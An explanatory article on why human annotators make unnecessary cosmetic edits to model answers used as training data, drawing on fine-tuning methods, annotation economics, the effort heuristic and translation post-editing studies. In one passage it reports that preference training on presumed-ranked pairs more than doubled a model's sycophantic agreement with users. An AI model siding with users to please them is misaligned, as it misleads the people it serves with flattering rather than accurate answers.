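# Cosmetic Edits and Ownership Effects When People Revise Model Outputs for Training Data

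## What happens to a model's answer after a person edits it?

A language model is a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers first train it on large amounts of existing text, then train it further to answer questions the way people want. This later stage requires examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. People supply some of this material by writing answers from scratch and by ranking or editing answers that a model has produced.

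An edited answer is often better than the original, and developers usually treat it as better. But an editor may also make a cosmetic edit, or token edit ("token" in the sense of "done for show"), which rewords a sentence that had nothing wrong with it. Such an edit doesn't change the answer's meaning or correctness, and independent readers don't find the result better. Paid editors may make cosmetic edits as an effort signal, to show an employer or reviewer that they did some work. Editors may also sincerely prefer the new version because they helped write it. Psychologists call this tendency the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble themselves.

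### One answer, three uses

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and the model writes:

> Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so pasta needs more time to cook.

The advice about pasta is right, but the explanation is wrong because the boiling point falls with air pressure as altitude increases. An annotator, a person who produces or judges training data, replaces "higher" with "lower" and submits the sentence. The developer now has a question *x*, the model's answer *y* and the edited answer *y′*. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that the edited answer can serve as a text to imitate, half of a preference pair, or the basis of a cost.

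Imitation is the simplest. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that the edited answer becomes more probable as a reply to the question. The quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y'_i \mid x,\, y'_{<i})$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the edited answer, given the question and the tokens before it. (A token here is a unit of text, a word or a fragment of one. The "token" in "token edit" is a different word for practical purposes.) The model's original answer plays no part in this calculation. Training makes "lower" more probable, and it also makes more probable all the words that the annotator left alone.

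The developer can instead keep both versions and record that *y′* beat *y*. This is an edited pair. To learn from pairs, developers need some assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

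Every answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The logistic function σ turns the gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. A reward model is a separate model that estimates these scores from recorded preferences. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(*r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser)), which shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

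Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the score of an answer is how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model. Call that score *s*. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a pair with winner *w* and loser *l*:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(w) - s(l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

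The developer averages this loss over all pairs. Training raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers, and the pairs that the current model still orders wrongly have the most influence. β controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy. At the first step, the model and the reference copy are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whether the annotator corrected a falsehood or swapped one synonym for another.

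When a person edits a model's answer for preference data, the edited version is labelled as better than the original. In ordinary ranking, a judge compares two existing answers and can pick either. An editor starts with a preference and writes a text to fit it, which is why Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, regard such edits as a possible source of "reliable human preferences by construction". Cosmetic edits put that reliability in doubt, because any change at all automatically ranks the new version first. If the editor thinks the answer is already fine and leaves it alone, no pair is recorded. When Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, had annotators edit answers to 21 prompts, they got 0.95 pairs per prompt instead of one, because a single answer needed no change.

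There are still good reasons to want pairs made by revision. Ranking long answers is hard. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators agreed only moderately about which of two answers was better (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also marked passages they disliked, which a model then rewrote one by one. When human judges compared the trained models, one trained to prefer the fully rewritten answer to the original had an Elo rating of 1612, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary rankings. But the researchers warn that it is "not even clear that reward does improve at each revision step", since a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or aims. Because a model did the rewriting, the result supports revision in general more than human editing. The average can also improve even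 if many of the individual revisions made nothing better.

The remaining use treats the size of an edit as a penalty to minimize. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied writing assistants whose users correct drafts for their own purposes. They measured each correction by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited text, and took a larger distance to mean more effort for the user. They tried to lower the total distance over many tasks by having the system infer the user's preferences, such as bullet points, and add them to later prompts. A developer could also train the model itself, using the distance as a negative reward.

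### Counting the changes

Translators have been correcting machine output for much longer than annotators have been correcting chatbots. The trade calls this post-editing, and its standard measure is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced. It counts the fewest changes that turn the machine's text into the corrected one. Inserting, deleting or substituting a word costs one, and so does moving a run of words, however long the run and however far it travels. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. The formula, as *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017) sets it out, is

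$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{number of reference words}}$$

The text used to count the "reference words" in HTER's denominator has changed. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of translations prepared beforehand. They excluded the edited text because "crafty annotators" could improve their scores by making it longer. Later work commonly divides by the length of the edited text. In *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, an HTER of 37.43 for Russian prompts means editors had to change 37.43% of the words in the final version.

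The pasta sentence has sixteen words and two punctuation marks, so correcting "higher" gives 1/18. The table compares that correction with two other edits an annotator might have made to the same sentence.

| Kind of edit | Result | Changes | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Water boils at a **lower** temperature in the mountains, so pasta needs more time to cook. | 1 substitution | 1/18 = 5.6% |
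| Preferential | Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so pasta **takes longer** to cook. | 2 substitutions, 1 deletion | 3/17 = 17.6% |
| Cosmetic | Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so pasta **requires additional** time to cook. | 2 substitutions | 2/18 = 11.1% |

An essential edit makes a text accurate, grammatical or understandable. Translation researchers call a change to wording that was already correct "preferential". Such a change may reflect real taste, since plenty of readers would rather have "takes longer" than "needs more time". The table can't show that the last edit is cosmetic; for that, readers would have to compare "requires additional" with "needs more" and find the edited wording no better. Until somebody asks them, it is a preferential edit of unknown value. Both of these edits leave the false statement about boiling in place, so the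 annotator has over-edited one half of the sentence and under-edited the other. The edit that corrects the statement is the only one that matters to a reader at altitude, and it has the lowest HTER of the three.

Snover and colleagues recognised that counting word edits can overstate a translation's errors. In one of their examples, a fluent machine translation differs in meaning from a human one only by omitting the word "American", yet it needs four edits to match the thirteen-word reference, an edit rate of 31%. They therefore had people edit the machine's text towards the nearest acceptable version, and coached them to change as little as possible. The average edit rate was 49.6% against the existing translations and 33.5% against these edited versions. They warned that annotators who are not trying to minimise their changes produce much higher rates, which no longer reflect the smallest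 necessary correction. The Aya instructions also asked editors to keep their changes minimal.

Few annotators of chatbot answers receive that kind of coaching, and without it the number depends on who is editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares two groups of editors.

The average HTER was more than ten points higher for specialists in language technology than for translators, who were more used to post-editing guidelines. In *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, do Carmo and Kanojia (2024) caution that researchers and companies often treat edit distances as measures of both the editors' work and the real errors in the machine's text, although the distances capture this correction work imperfectly. The warning applies equally to a developer who uses edit distance to penalize a model, because the model would be penalized more for the swap to "requires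 additional" than for its mistake about physics.

### Necessity, improvement and motive

The claims that an edit was unnecessary, that it improved nothing, and that the editor was only trying to look busy are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence. Someone who knows the subject and the language can judge whether an edit was necessary by looking for faults in the original text. Readers who compare the two versions without knowing which came first can best judge whether the edit improved the text. To learn the editor's motive, a researcher has to find out what the editor was told, how the pay worked and who would check the result, or run an experiment that varies one of those things.

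Whether a sentence needed editing, whether the edit improved it, and why the annotator made the edit are separate questions. If the correct word is "lower", an annotator who changes "higher" to "much higher" has edited a sentence that needed editing but has not improved it. The change to "takes longer" was unnecessary but may still please most readers. An annotator who corrects "higher" to "lower" mainly so that a reviewer will notice has both signaled effort and fixed the answer.

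A needless edit does not prove that the editor was trying to look diligent. The person who wrote "requires additional time" may have had that motive, but may also have thought a formal tone suited the task, misremembered a style guide, or taken an instruction to edit the answer literally. Gao and colleagues saw something like this literal reading when they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to simulate a user. When asked directly to edit a draft, GPT-4 always made changes, even if the draft already met the preferences it had been given. The researchers avoided this by first asking whether the draft was satisfactory and requesting an edit only if it was not. No wage or supervisor was involved, so the request alone was enough to produce needless edits. A language model is weak evidence about people, but the result is a reason to consider task wording as a possible cause of their needless edits.

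Even a necessary edit that improves the text can be bad training data. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians could correct notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the model's inputs do not support. For example, a doctor may add an observation that nobody had recorded. This improves the note, but a model trained to reproduce the note learns to supply details it has no source for. In a partly synthetic dataset of hospital summaries, training on the raw edits increased unsupported content. Filtering out unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's personal style kept much of the benefit and largely avoided the harm.

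### What developers disclose

Meta's report on the Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives an unusually explicit account of an editing step. Annotators conversed with the models and at each turn compared answers from two different models, rating the one they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then added an editing step "to encourage annotators to further improve the preferred response", either by editing it directly or by prompting the model with feedback to refine it. A portion of the data therefore contained three answers, ranked "edited > chosen > rejected".

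An "edited" answer may thus contain no words that a person typed. Its rank also has less support than those of the chosen and rejected answers. Annotators compare those two on a four-level scale, but Meta describes no similar rating of the edited answer against the chosen one, though it does mention general quality analysis and human evaluation of the data. When training the reward model for Llama 3, Meta also dropped a margin term it had used for Llama 2, which encouraged a wider gap in score when the annotator's preference was stronger.

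Meta discarded "samples with similar responses" before training, but it is unclear whether this removed cosmetic edits. If the filter compared the texts, it would have removed many light edits, including one-word corrections of false statements. If it relied on the annotators' ratings, it would not have directly measured how the edited answer differed from the chosen one.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, described a similar arrangement in *Command A* (2025). Its annotators rate two answers, and if the ratings differ and the better answer falls short of the top mark, Cohere asks the annotator to improve it. Cohere trains the language model to imitate the rewrite and also uses it in preference pairs for both the language model and the reward model. Annotators can decline to rewrite an answer by giving it the top mark. Cohere excludes ties from the pairs. It does not specify in the paper whether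 anyone rates the rewrite. For preference data on tasks where the model uses tools, Cohere takes a majority vote of at least three annotators.

For *HelpSteer3* (2025), NVIDIA had some annotators write feedback on answers and separate pools of annotators edit the answers based on that feedback. The company later trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3 data, human preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, and synthetic safety examples.

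Other developers build pairs with little human involvement. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI paired reasonably good answers with deliberately worse ones, on the theory that the gap between the two matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data included 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer, 125,000 pairs ranked by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The large-and-small pairs are also ordered by construction, in this case on the presumption that larger models write better answers. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please) more than doubled. Training on the large-and-small pairs alone produced a higher rate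 than training on the judged pairs alone. These results come from one family of models, but they suggest that a presumed ranking can pass on traits that nobody meant to reward.

Closed developers tend to disclose less. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI refers to information that its users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", a description broad enough to cover edits, rankings and answers written from scratch.

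StepFun, a Chinese developer, has published figures on how much its annotators type. They use a tool called onPanda to make what Yang and colleagues call token-level corrections, where a token is a unit of text. The annotator finds the first unsuitable token and either picks a replacement from the model's candidates or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. Across the approved answers in production, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, annotators selected 2.1% from the candidates, and they typed 0.9% by hand. Those percentages understate the annotators' influence, because each correction also makes the model rewrite the text after it. Someone who swaps one acceptable word for another near the start of an answer may replace most of what follows.

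## Why would anyone change a text that needs no change?

Swapping one acceptable phrase for another takes time and doesn't help the person who reads the answer. It may still help the annotator, if whoever approves the work takes any change as a sign that somebody read the text. Bernstein, Little and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation in *Soylent* (2010). Their software sent passages from users' documents to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, where workers shortened or proofread them. The researchers used 8,809 workers over 2,256 tasks, and their rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of results from open-ended tasks were poor.

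### Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers

Bernstein and colleagues describe workers at two extremes of effort. The "Lazy Turker" does the minimum needed to get paid. One of them, asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men* from a high school essay site, inserted a single character. The "Eager Beaver" tries to be helpful and does too much. One of these workers, asked to reword a phrase, replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives in a row, from "principal" to "critical", and left the sentence ungrammatical.

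The researchers give the same explanation for the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver. Each wants to "clearly signal to the requester that they have completed the work", where the requester is whoever posted the task. Without clear guidelines, the Lazy Turker makes the easiest change that shows any work, and the Eager Beaver makes too many changes.

Neither example is a cosmetic edit in the strict sense. The single-character edit corrected the spelling of "comradeship", and the 2015 version of the Soylent paper adds that this was the only word in the paragraph that the worker's browser would have underlined. The edit was essential, but the worker failed to fix anything else. The ten adjectives made the sentence worse, which a cosmetic edit need not do.

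The 30% figure covers bad results of all kinds, so it doesn't estimate how often people make cosmetic edits. The researchers found that 37 of 126 suggestions for shortening a text were ungrammatical, as were 28 of 62 suggested corrections in the proofreading test. Some workers cut the novel's title to *Of Mice*, and others changed the paragraph to call the book a movie. A grammatical but pointless synonym would have passed these checks.

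The researchers inferred the motive from what workers submitted. They report no interviews about it and no experiment that varied who would check the work. In their experience, lower pay slowed the work without lowering its quality. In the 2015 version, they also find Eager Beavers on Wikipedia, where volunteers try hard to make edits, introduce errors and often see other people undo their work. If those volunteers are also signalling, they do it for standing among other editors, since nobody pays them.

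### When a trivial edit pays

Suppose an annotator reads a model's answer carefully and finds nothing wrong with it. If they submit it unchanged, the reviewer can't tell whether they read it. Say the reviewer rejects 10% of good answers that come back unchanged and 4% of good answers with a visible edit. A rejection costs the annotator $3 ($2 in lost pay and $1 in damage to their record). Replacing a word with a synonym takes 5 cents' worth of time.

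Leaving the answer alone then has an expected cost of 10% of $3, or 30 cents. The synonym brings this down to 12 cents, plus 5 cents for the time, or 17 cents in all. In general, a trivial edit to a good answer pays when

$$(q_0 - q_1)\,L > c$$

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the chances of rejection without and with the edit, *L* is the loss from a rejection and *c* is the cost of making the edit. With these numbers, the edit pays whenever it lowers the chance of rejection by more than 1.7 percentage points. An annotator needs only a mild worry about the reviewer to reach that point.

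The amount a worker could lose matters as much as the suspicion. Soylent paid 5 cents for each rewrite in its shortening test. If a worker had only those 5 cents to lose and a trivial edit took 1 cent's worth of time, the edit would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of rejection by more than 20 percentage points. The signalling explanation therefore predicts more needless edits where each item pays well, or where a rejection can lead to the loss of future work.

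Now suppose the answer contains a mistake, such as the claim that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. Typing "lower" takes a second, but an annotator who is unsure of the physics has to look it up, which takes 45 cents' worth of time. Suppose also that leaving the mistake in raises the chance of rejection by only ten percentage points, because reviewers catch few mistakes.

| Answer | What the annotator does | Cost of time | Chance of rejection | Expected total cost |
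|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Leaves it alone | 0¢ | 10% | 30¢ |
| Good | Swaps a synonym | 5¢ | 4% | **17¢** |
| Faulty | Leaves it alone | 0¢ | 20% | 60¢ |
| Faulty | Swaps a synonym | 5¢ | 14% | **47¢** |
| Faulty | Checks and corrects it | 45¢ | 4% | 57¢ |

Correcting the faulty answer costs the annotator 57 cents and leaving it alone costs 60, so if those were the only options, the annotator would correct it. But swapping in a synonym costs less than either, so the annotator does that instead. The developer then receives an edited pair in which both answers contain the same mistake.

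A reviewer could try to prevent needless edits by trusting untouched answers more. If the reviewer rejected only 4% of good answers, edited or not, the annotator would have no reason to touch up a good one. But the annotator would leave the faulty answer alone too, because the expected cost of doing so would fall to 42 cents, compared with 57 cents for correcting it. To make the correction worthwhile, the reviewer would also have to catch more than 15% of uncorrected mistakes instead of 10%.

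These calculations hold the reviewer's suspicion fixed, but in practice it would depend on what annotators do. Suppose one annotator in ten submits answers without reading them, half of all answers are good, and everyone else corrects the faulty ones. If the careful annotators leave good answers alone, 18% of the untouched submissions come from people who did not read them. If the careful annotators touch up four good answers in five, that share rises to 53%. The reviewer then has more reason to distrust an untouched answer, which gives the remaining careful annotators more reason to change something. People who don't read the answers can swap a synonym just as easily, and once they do, the reviewer can learn almost nothing from a visible edit about who read the text.

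### Do people mistake effort for quality?

A reviewer may favour an edited answer simply because the edit is some evidence that the annotator opened it. Reviewers may also believe that more work makes a better text. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the effort heuristic, after a 2004 paper of that name by Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, who tested it in three experiments.

In one experiment, people read a poem after being told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more, rated its quality higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another, people compared two abstract paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26, with the times swapped for half the participants. They tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In the last,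 people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour and were told that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. They rated that piece higher when it had supposedly taken longer, particularly when a blurry picture made its quality hard to see.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, with uneven results. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the painting result held up with Mechanical Turk workers but the poem result did not. A revised version of the poem experiment on Prolific, another platform for recruiting participants, gave mixed results. The poem is the closer match to a chatbot's answer because it is a text, but people in the painting experiment compared two works directly, much as a reviewer compares an answer before and after editing.

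Whether effort counts in a work's favour also depends on what people believe good work requires. In experiments by Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, participants inferred quality from effort only when the researchers had prompted them to think that good art takes effort, and not when the prompt was that it takes talent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, studied drawings of the kind people make in everyday creativity tests and report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counted against the work. A review of AI-made art, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, raises the possibility that people assume AI works quickly, which would count against its output if they judge by effort.

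None of these experiments involved reviewers of training data. By analogy, though, a reviewer who sees tracked changes and the minutes spent on each item would be more likely to think about effort than one who sees only the finished answer. The result with the blurry armour suggests that people are most tempted to judge by effort when quality is hard to assess, as it is when a reviewer does not know the subject. The signalling explanation does not depend on reviewers judging by effort, because annotators will make trivial edits if they believe, even wrongly, that reviewers reward such edits.

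### The urge to do something

A person might also edit because doing nothing feels negligent, even with no reviewer in mind. Action bias is a preference for acting when doing nothing would work as well or better. In *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers jumped to one side in 93.7% of them. They saved about 13% of kicks when they jumped (36 of 268) and 33% when they stayed in the centre (6 of 18).

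The researchers used norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986, to explain why goalkeepers jump so often. According to the theory, a bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine having acted differently, and this is easier when they did something unusual. In most situations inaction is normal, so people regret harmful actions more than harmful omissions. Goalkeepers normally jump, so conceding a goal while standing still should feel worse than conceding one after jumping.

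A survey of 32 professional goalkeepers in Israel gave this partial support. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre. The goalkeepers also rated how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after each choice. Fifteen gave every choice the worst possible rating, and two others gave every choice the same, less severe rating. Of the 15 whose ratings differed between choices, 11 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

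The claim that goalkeepers are making a mistake has less support. If they stayed in the centre more often, kickers would start aiming at the sides, a point that Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge but leave for later research. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) examines this objection using several datasets, including 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, and finds that goalkeepers come close to their best strategy once the analysis accounts for how kickers would respond. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, likewise conclude that frequent jumping does not indicate bias. FORRT's *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* lists the outcome of their replication as "statistically successful but flawed".

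The penalty kicks are therefore poor evidence that people act when they should not. Norm theory still makes a testable prediction about editing. Where changing the text is the norm, editors should feel worse about missing a fault in an answer they left alone than about missing the same fault in one they edited. Where the norm is to leave good text alone, the feeling should reverse, and editors should become too reluctant to make changes.

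Business forecasters resemble annotators more closely than goalkeepers do, because they too receive a computer's output and decide whether to change it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that many of the forecasters' adjustments were small, some very small, as if they wanted "to show that they were still doing their job". A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early than those that come up later, when they are tired and feel they have done enough.

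It is easier to tell whether a change improved a forecast than a sentence, because the forecast can later be compared with actual sales. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020) reports that in a supply-chain company Fildes and Goodwin studied, 51.3% of the adjustments based on market intelligence improved accuracy. For the smallest adjustments, the figure was under 45%. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) reports that, across six datasets from several industries, adjusting a forecast improved its accuracy and reduced its bias only about half the time.

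These results establish that professionals make many small changes that don't help, but the reason is less certain. Forecasters may have sincerely misread random movements in sales as trends, and the account of the review meetings is an anecdote. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, gives the common advice to make people document and justify every adjustment. If signalling is the cause, this should work well, because a trivial edit would cost more than 5 cents once the annotator had to think of a reason for it.

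### Other reasons to edit

Signalling is only one possible explanation for needless edits, and a developer who wants fewer of them has to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If annotators are signalling, they should make fewer trivial edits when they know that nobody will review the work and that their pay is safe. They should also stop once they have something to show, since an annotator who has just corrected a false statement has less need to swap a synonym in the next sentence. The behaviour in the review meetings fits this last prediction, although tiredness alone could produce it.

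Some of these edits may reflect real taste. Good prose has no single correct form, and developers collect preference data partly to learn which of several correct answers people like. An annotator who changes "requires additional time" to "needs more time" may have a better sense of style than the model. On this view, many edits that look pointless to a researcher are the information the developer is paying for. Bernstein and colleagues saw a disagreement of this sort when workers removed triple dashes that a draft's author evidently liked.

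Edits made from taste go in one direction. Suppose one group of annotators receives a sentence with "needs more time" and another receives the same sentence with "requires additional time". Annotators who prefer the plainer wording will change the second version and leave the first alone, while those who only want to show that they made a change should alter both about equally often. If the taste is widely shared, independent readers who don't know which version came first will also choose the edited one more than half the time. If they split evenly, the annotator may still have been sincere, but the developer has learned only one person's preference.

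Vague guidelines can lead annotators to make needless edits. An instruction to "improve this answer" doesn't say they may leave it alone, so a conscientious annotator who thinks the answer is fine may change it anyway because that is the job. Soylent's instructions required workers in the first stage to "identify at least one area" that could be shortened, and required those who checked the rewrites to choose at least one with significant style errors. A worker who found none could not follow the instructions honestly. GPT-4's needless edits in the experiments by Gao and colleagues also fit this explanation.

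If guidelines cause needless edits, adding "leave the answer unchanged if it is already good" should reduce them even when pay is guaranteed and nobody reviews the work. If signalling is the cause, the instruction should make little difference under those conditions, because annotators would already be making few such edits. If reviewers keep rejecting unchanged answers, annotators who edit as a signal will learn to ignore the instruction.

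An annotator may change a good text because they assume it must be faulty. People seldom send a text to an editor for no reason, so an annotator can sensibly take the request as evidence of a fault. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers in a queue contain a mistake and a careful annotator misses a quarter of those mistakes. The annotator will find nothing wrong in 40 answers, but 20 of those will be faulty, so distrusting an apparently good answer will be right half the time. If only 20 answers in 100 were faulty, the same annotator would find nothing wrong in 85, of which 5 would contain a mistake.

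People may change a text that needs no change because they expect to find errors in it. Expectations do affect how people read. Joseph Williams's 1981 essay *The Phenomenology of Error* contained about a hundred deliberate errors, and teachers who would have marked such errors in a student's paper could read past them in a scholarly journal. A reader quoted in Language Log's *The phenomenology of error* recalls the essay's "unforgettable surprise ending". But overlooking real errors when none are expected doesn't establish that readers who expect errors will invent them, as this explanation requires.

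Annotators may edit a good answer because they expect it to have something wrong with it. This explanation, unlike the others, predicts that the same answer will attract more edits when it arrives among bad answers than among good ones, with the instructions, pay and review held constant. It also predicts fewer edits when annotators are told that an expert has already approved the answer. If asked privately, people who edit for this reason should say the original probably had something wrong with it, while those who are signalling or taking the instructions literally should say it was fine.

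Some unnecessary edits come from professional habit. Experienced editors work fast because they apply lists of words to avoid, learned from publishers, clients and teachers, without weighing whether a particular reader would care. In a 2009 comment on Language Log's *Even more Phenomenology of Error*, the copyeditor Amy Reynaldo describes working for a client who bans most uses of "due to", as well as "since" meaning "because". Reynaldo notices those words immediately in that client's texts but passes over them in anything else, including Reynaldo's own writing.

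Habit and taste both produce changes in one direction, so the test with "needs more" and "requires additional" cannot separate them. Reynaldo's description suggests checking instead whether editors make the same choice when they read for pleasure or write for themselves. If habit is responsible, annotators trained under the same style guide should also make the same needless changes, and should keep making them for a while after a new employer tells them to stop. Training can also reduce editing. In the comparison of post-editors described earlier, translators familiar with post-editing guidelines changed less of the machine's text than language-technology specialists did.

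## How often do translators make unnecessary changes to machine translations?

Translators who correct machine output often follow written rules about what to change and what to leave alone, so researchers can check each edit against the rules. Researchers have judged between 16% and 64% of edits unnecessary, depending on the study and the translation system. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and how strictly they judged faults.

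### The counts

The lowest figures come from de Almeida's doctoral thesis, *Translating the post-editor* (2013), in which eight people corrected machine translations into French and ten corrected translations into Brazilian Portuguese. All the texts came from the information-technology industry. De Almeida separated essential changes from preferential ones, which alter wording that was already grammatical and accurate. Koponen and Salmi (2017) report in *Post-editing quality* that preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of the cases de Almeida analysed, depending on the language. The post-editors missed an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced a new error in about 5%. If those cases include the missed changes, the preferential share of the edits people did make was a little higher, at most 29%.

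Koponen and Salmi also ran a small study. Five translation students corrected a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word BBC page about how readers can send in material. Their instructions for this "light" post-editing were to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, get the meaning and grammar right, and change the sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. The researchers counted only essential edits as necessary.

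The students edited 679 words, and 235 of those edits (34%, the figure in the paper's abstract) were correct but unnecessary. The paper's conclusion gives 38%, which is the unnecessary share of the 620 correct edits. Another 36 edits were unnecessary and introduced an error, so 271 edits, or 40% of the total, were unnecessary.

Of the five students, one edited 169 words and another only 89. The student who edited least had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary (64%), but also accounted for more than half of the faults that the group left in the text.

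Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the analysis to 33 students and compared three kinds of translation system. Rule-based systems apply handwritten grammar rules and dictionaries, statistical systems assemble phrases from past translations, and neural systems are the direct ancestors of today's language models. Each student edited nine sentences from each system under much the same instructions as before. Correct but unnecessary changes made up 26% of the edits to the statistical output, 35% of those to the neural output and 61% of those to the rule-based output.

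Two features of the rule-based text explain most of that 61%. Finnish verb endings already indicate "I" or "you", so the pronoun is optional. The rule-based system kept it in all 31 places where the English had one, while the neural system kept four, and the students deleted many of these pronouns. The rule-based system also used the plural "you" throughout, while the statistical system used the singular. Every student's text combined sentences from all three systems and therefore switched between the two forms, so some students changed the text to use one form. The researchers counted both changes as unnecessary because the Finnish was accurate and grammatical without them.

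Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, recruited ten English–Greek translators with more than five years' experience and ten novices with three years or less. Both groups corrected two texts of about 140 words each, translated by Google's neural system. They were told to make the translations fit to publish, but to keep as much of the machine's text as possible and avoid stylistic changes. Experienced translators made redundant edits to 5.69% of words and novices to 3.05%.

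Those percentages look much smaller than the Finnish ones because they are shares of all the words in the text, including the many that nobody changed. The table shows the Finnish and Greek results recalculated on a common basis. An edit counts as unnecessary if the machine's wording was already acceptable, whether or not the edit introduced an error.

| Study | Editors and system | Unnecessary share of edits | Acceptable words edited | Faulty words left alone |
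|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi | 5 students, mixed systems | 40% | 21% | 8% |
| Koponen and colleagues | 33 students, statistical | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Koponen and colleagues | 33 students, neural | 37% | 22% | 4% |
| Koponen and colleagues | 33 students, rule-based | 64% | 35% | 10% |
| Stasimioti and Sosoni | 10 experienced translators, neural | 28% | 10% | 28% |
| Stasimioti and Sosoni | 10 novices, neural | 29% | 8% | 46% |

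In the larger Finnish study, about 6% of unnecessary edits turned acceptable wording into an error. The figure was about a quarter for the experienced Greek translators and nearly half for the novices. In a preference pair made from the original and edited versions, each such edit would put the worse wording in the preferred version.

In the five-student study, 80% of changes to word order and 70% of deletions were unnecessary, while 84% of insertions were necessary. The pattern depends partly on the language, because Finnish word order is fairly free and most of the deletions removed optional pronouns.

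### Who decides that an edit was necessary?

To judge whether an edit was necessary, someone who knows both languages has to compare the machine's wording with the original and decide whether it was acceptable. Koponen and colleagues first assessed the same three edited texts separately. They then discussed their differences, listed every solution they would accept for each word and agreed on general principles. Two of them judged each of the remaining 30 texts, and on average they agreed about necessity for 90.45% of the edited words and about correctness for 95.34%.

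After correcting for chance, the judges agreed more about necessity than about correctness. Cohen's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, is roughly 0.8 for necessity and 0.6 for correctness. Raw agreement is higher for correctness mostly because about 94% of the edits were correct. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 89% of the time. For necessity, where the edits split more evenly, they would agree only about half the time.

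A kappa of 0.8 means the judges applied their rules consistently, but other judges might have chosen different rules. In the five-student study, the machine had translated the same English word as "production" in one sentence and "publication" in another. Koponen and Salmi decided that making the two match was unnecessary, because the text was for general readers and the task was light post-editing. Under the Greek guidelines, translators had to fix inconsistent terms, so the same edit could have counted as necessary.

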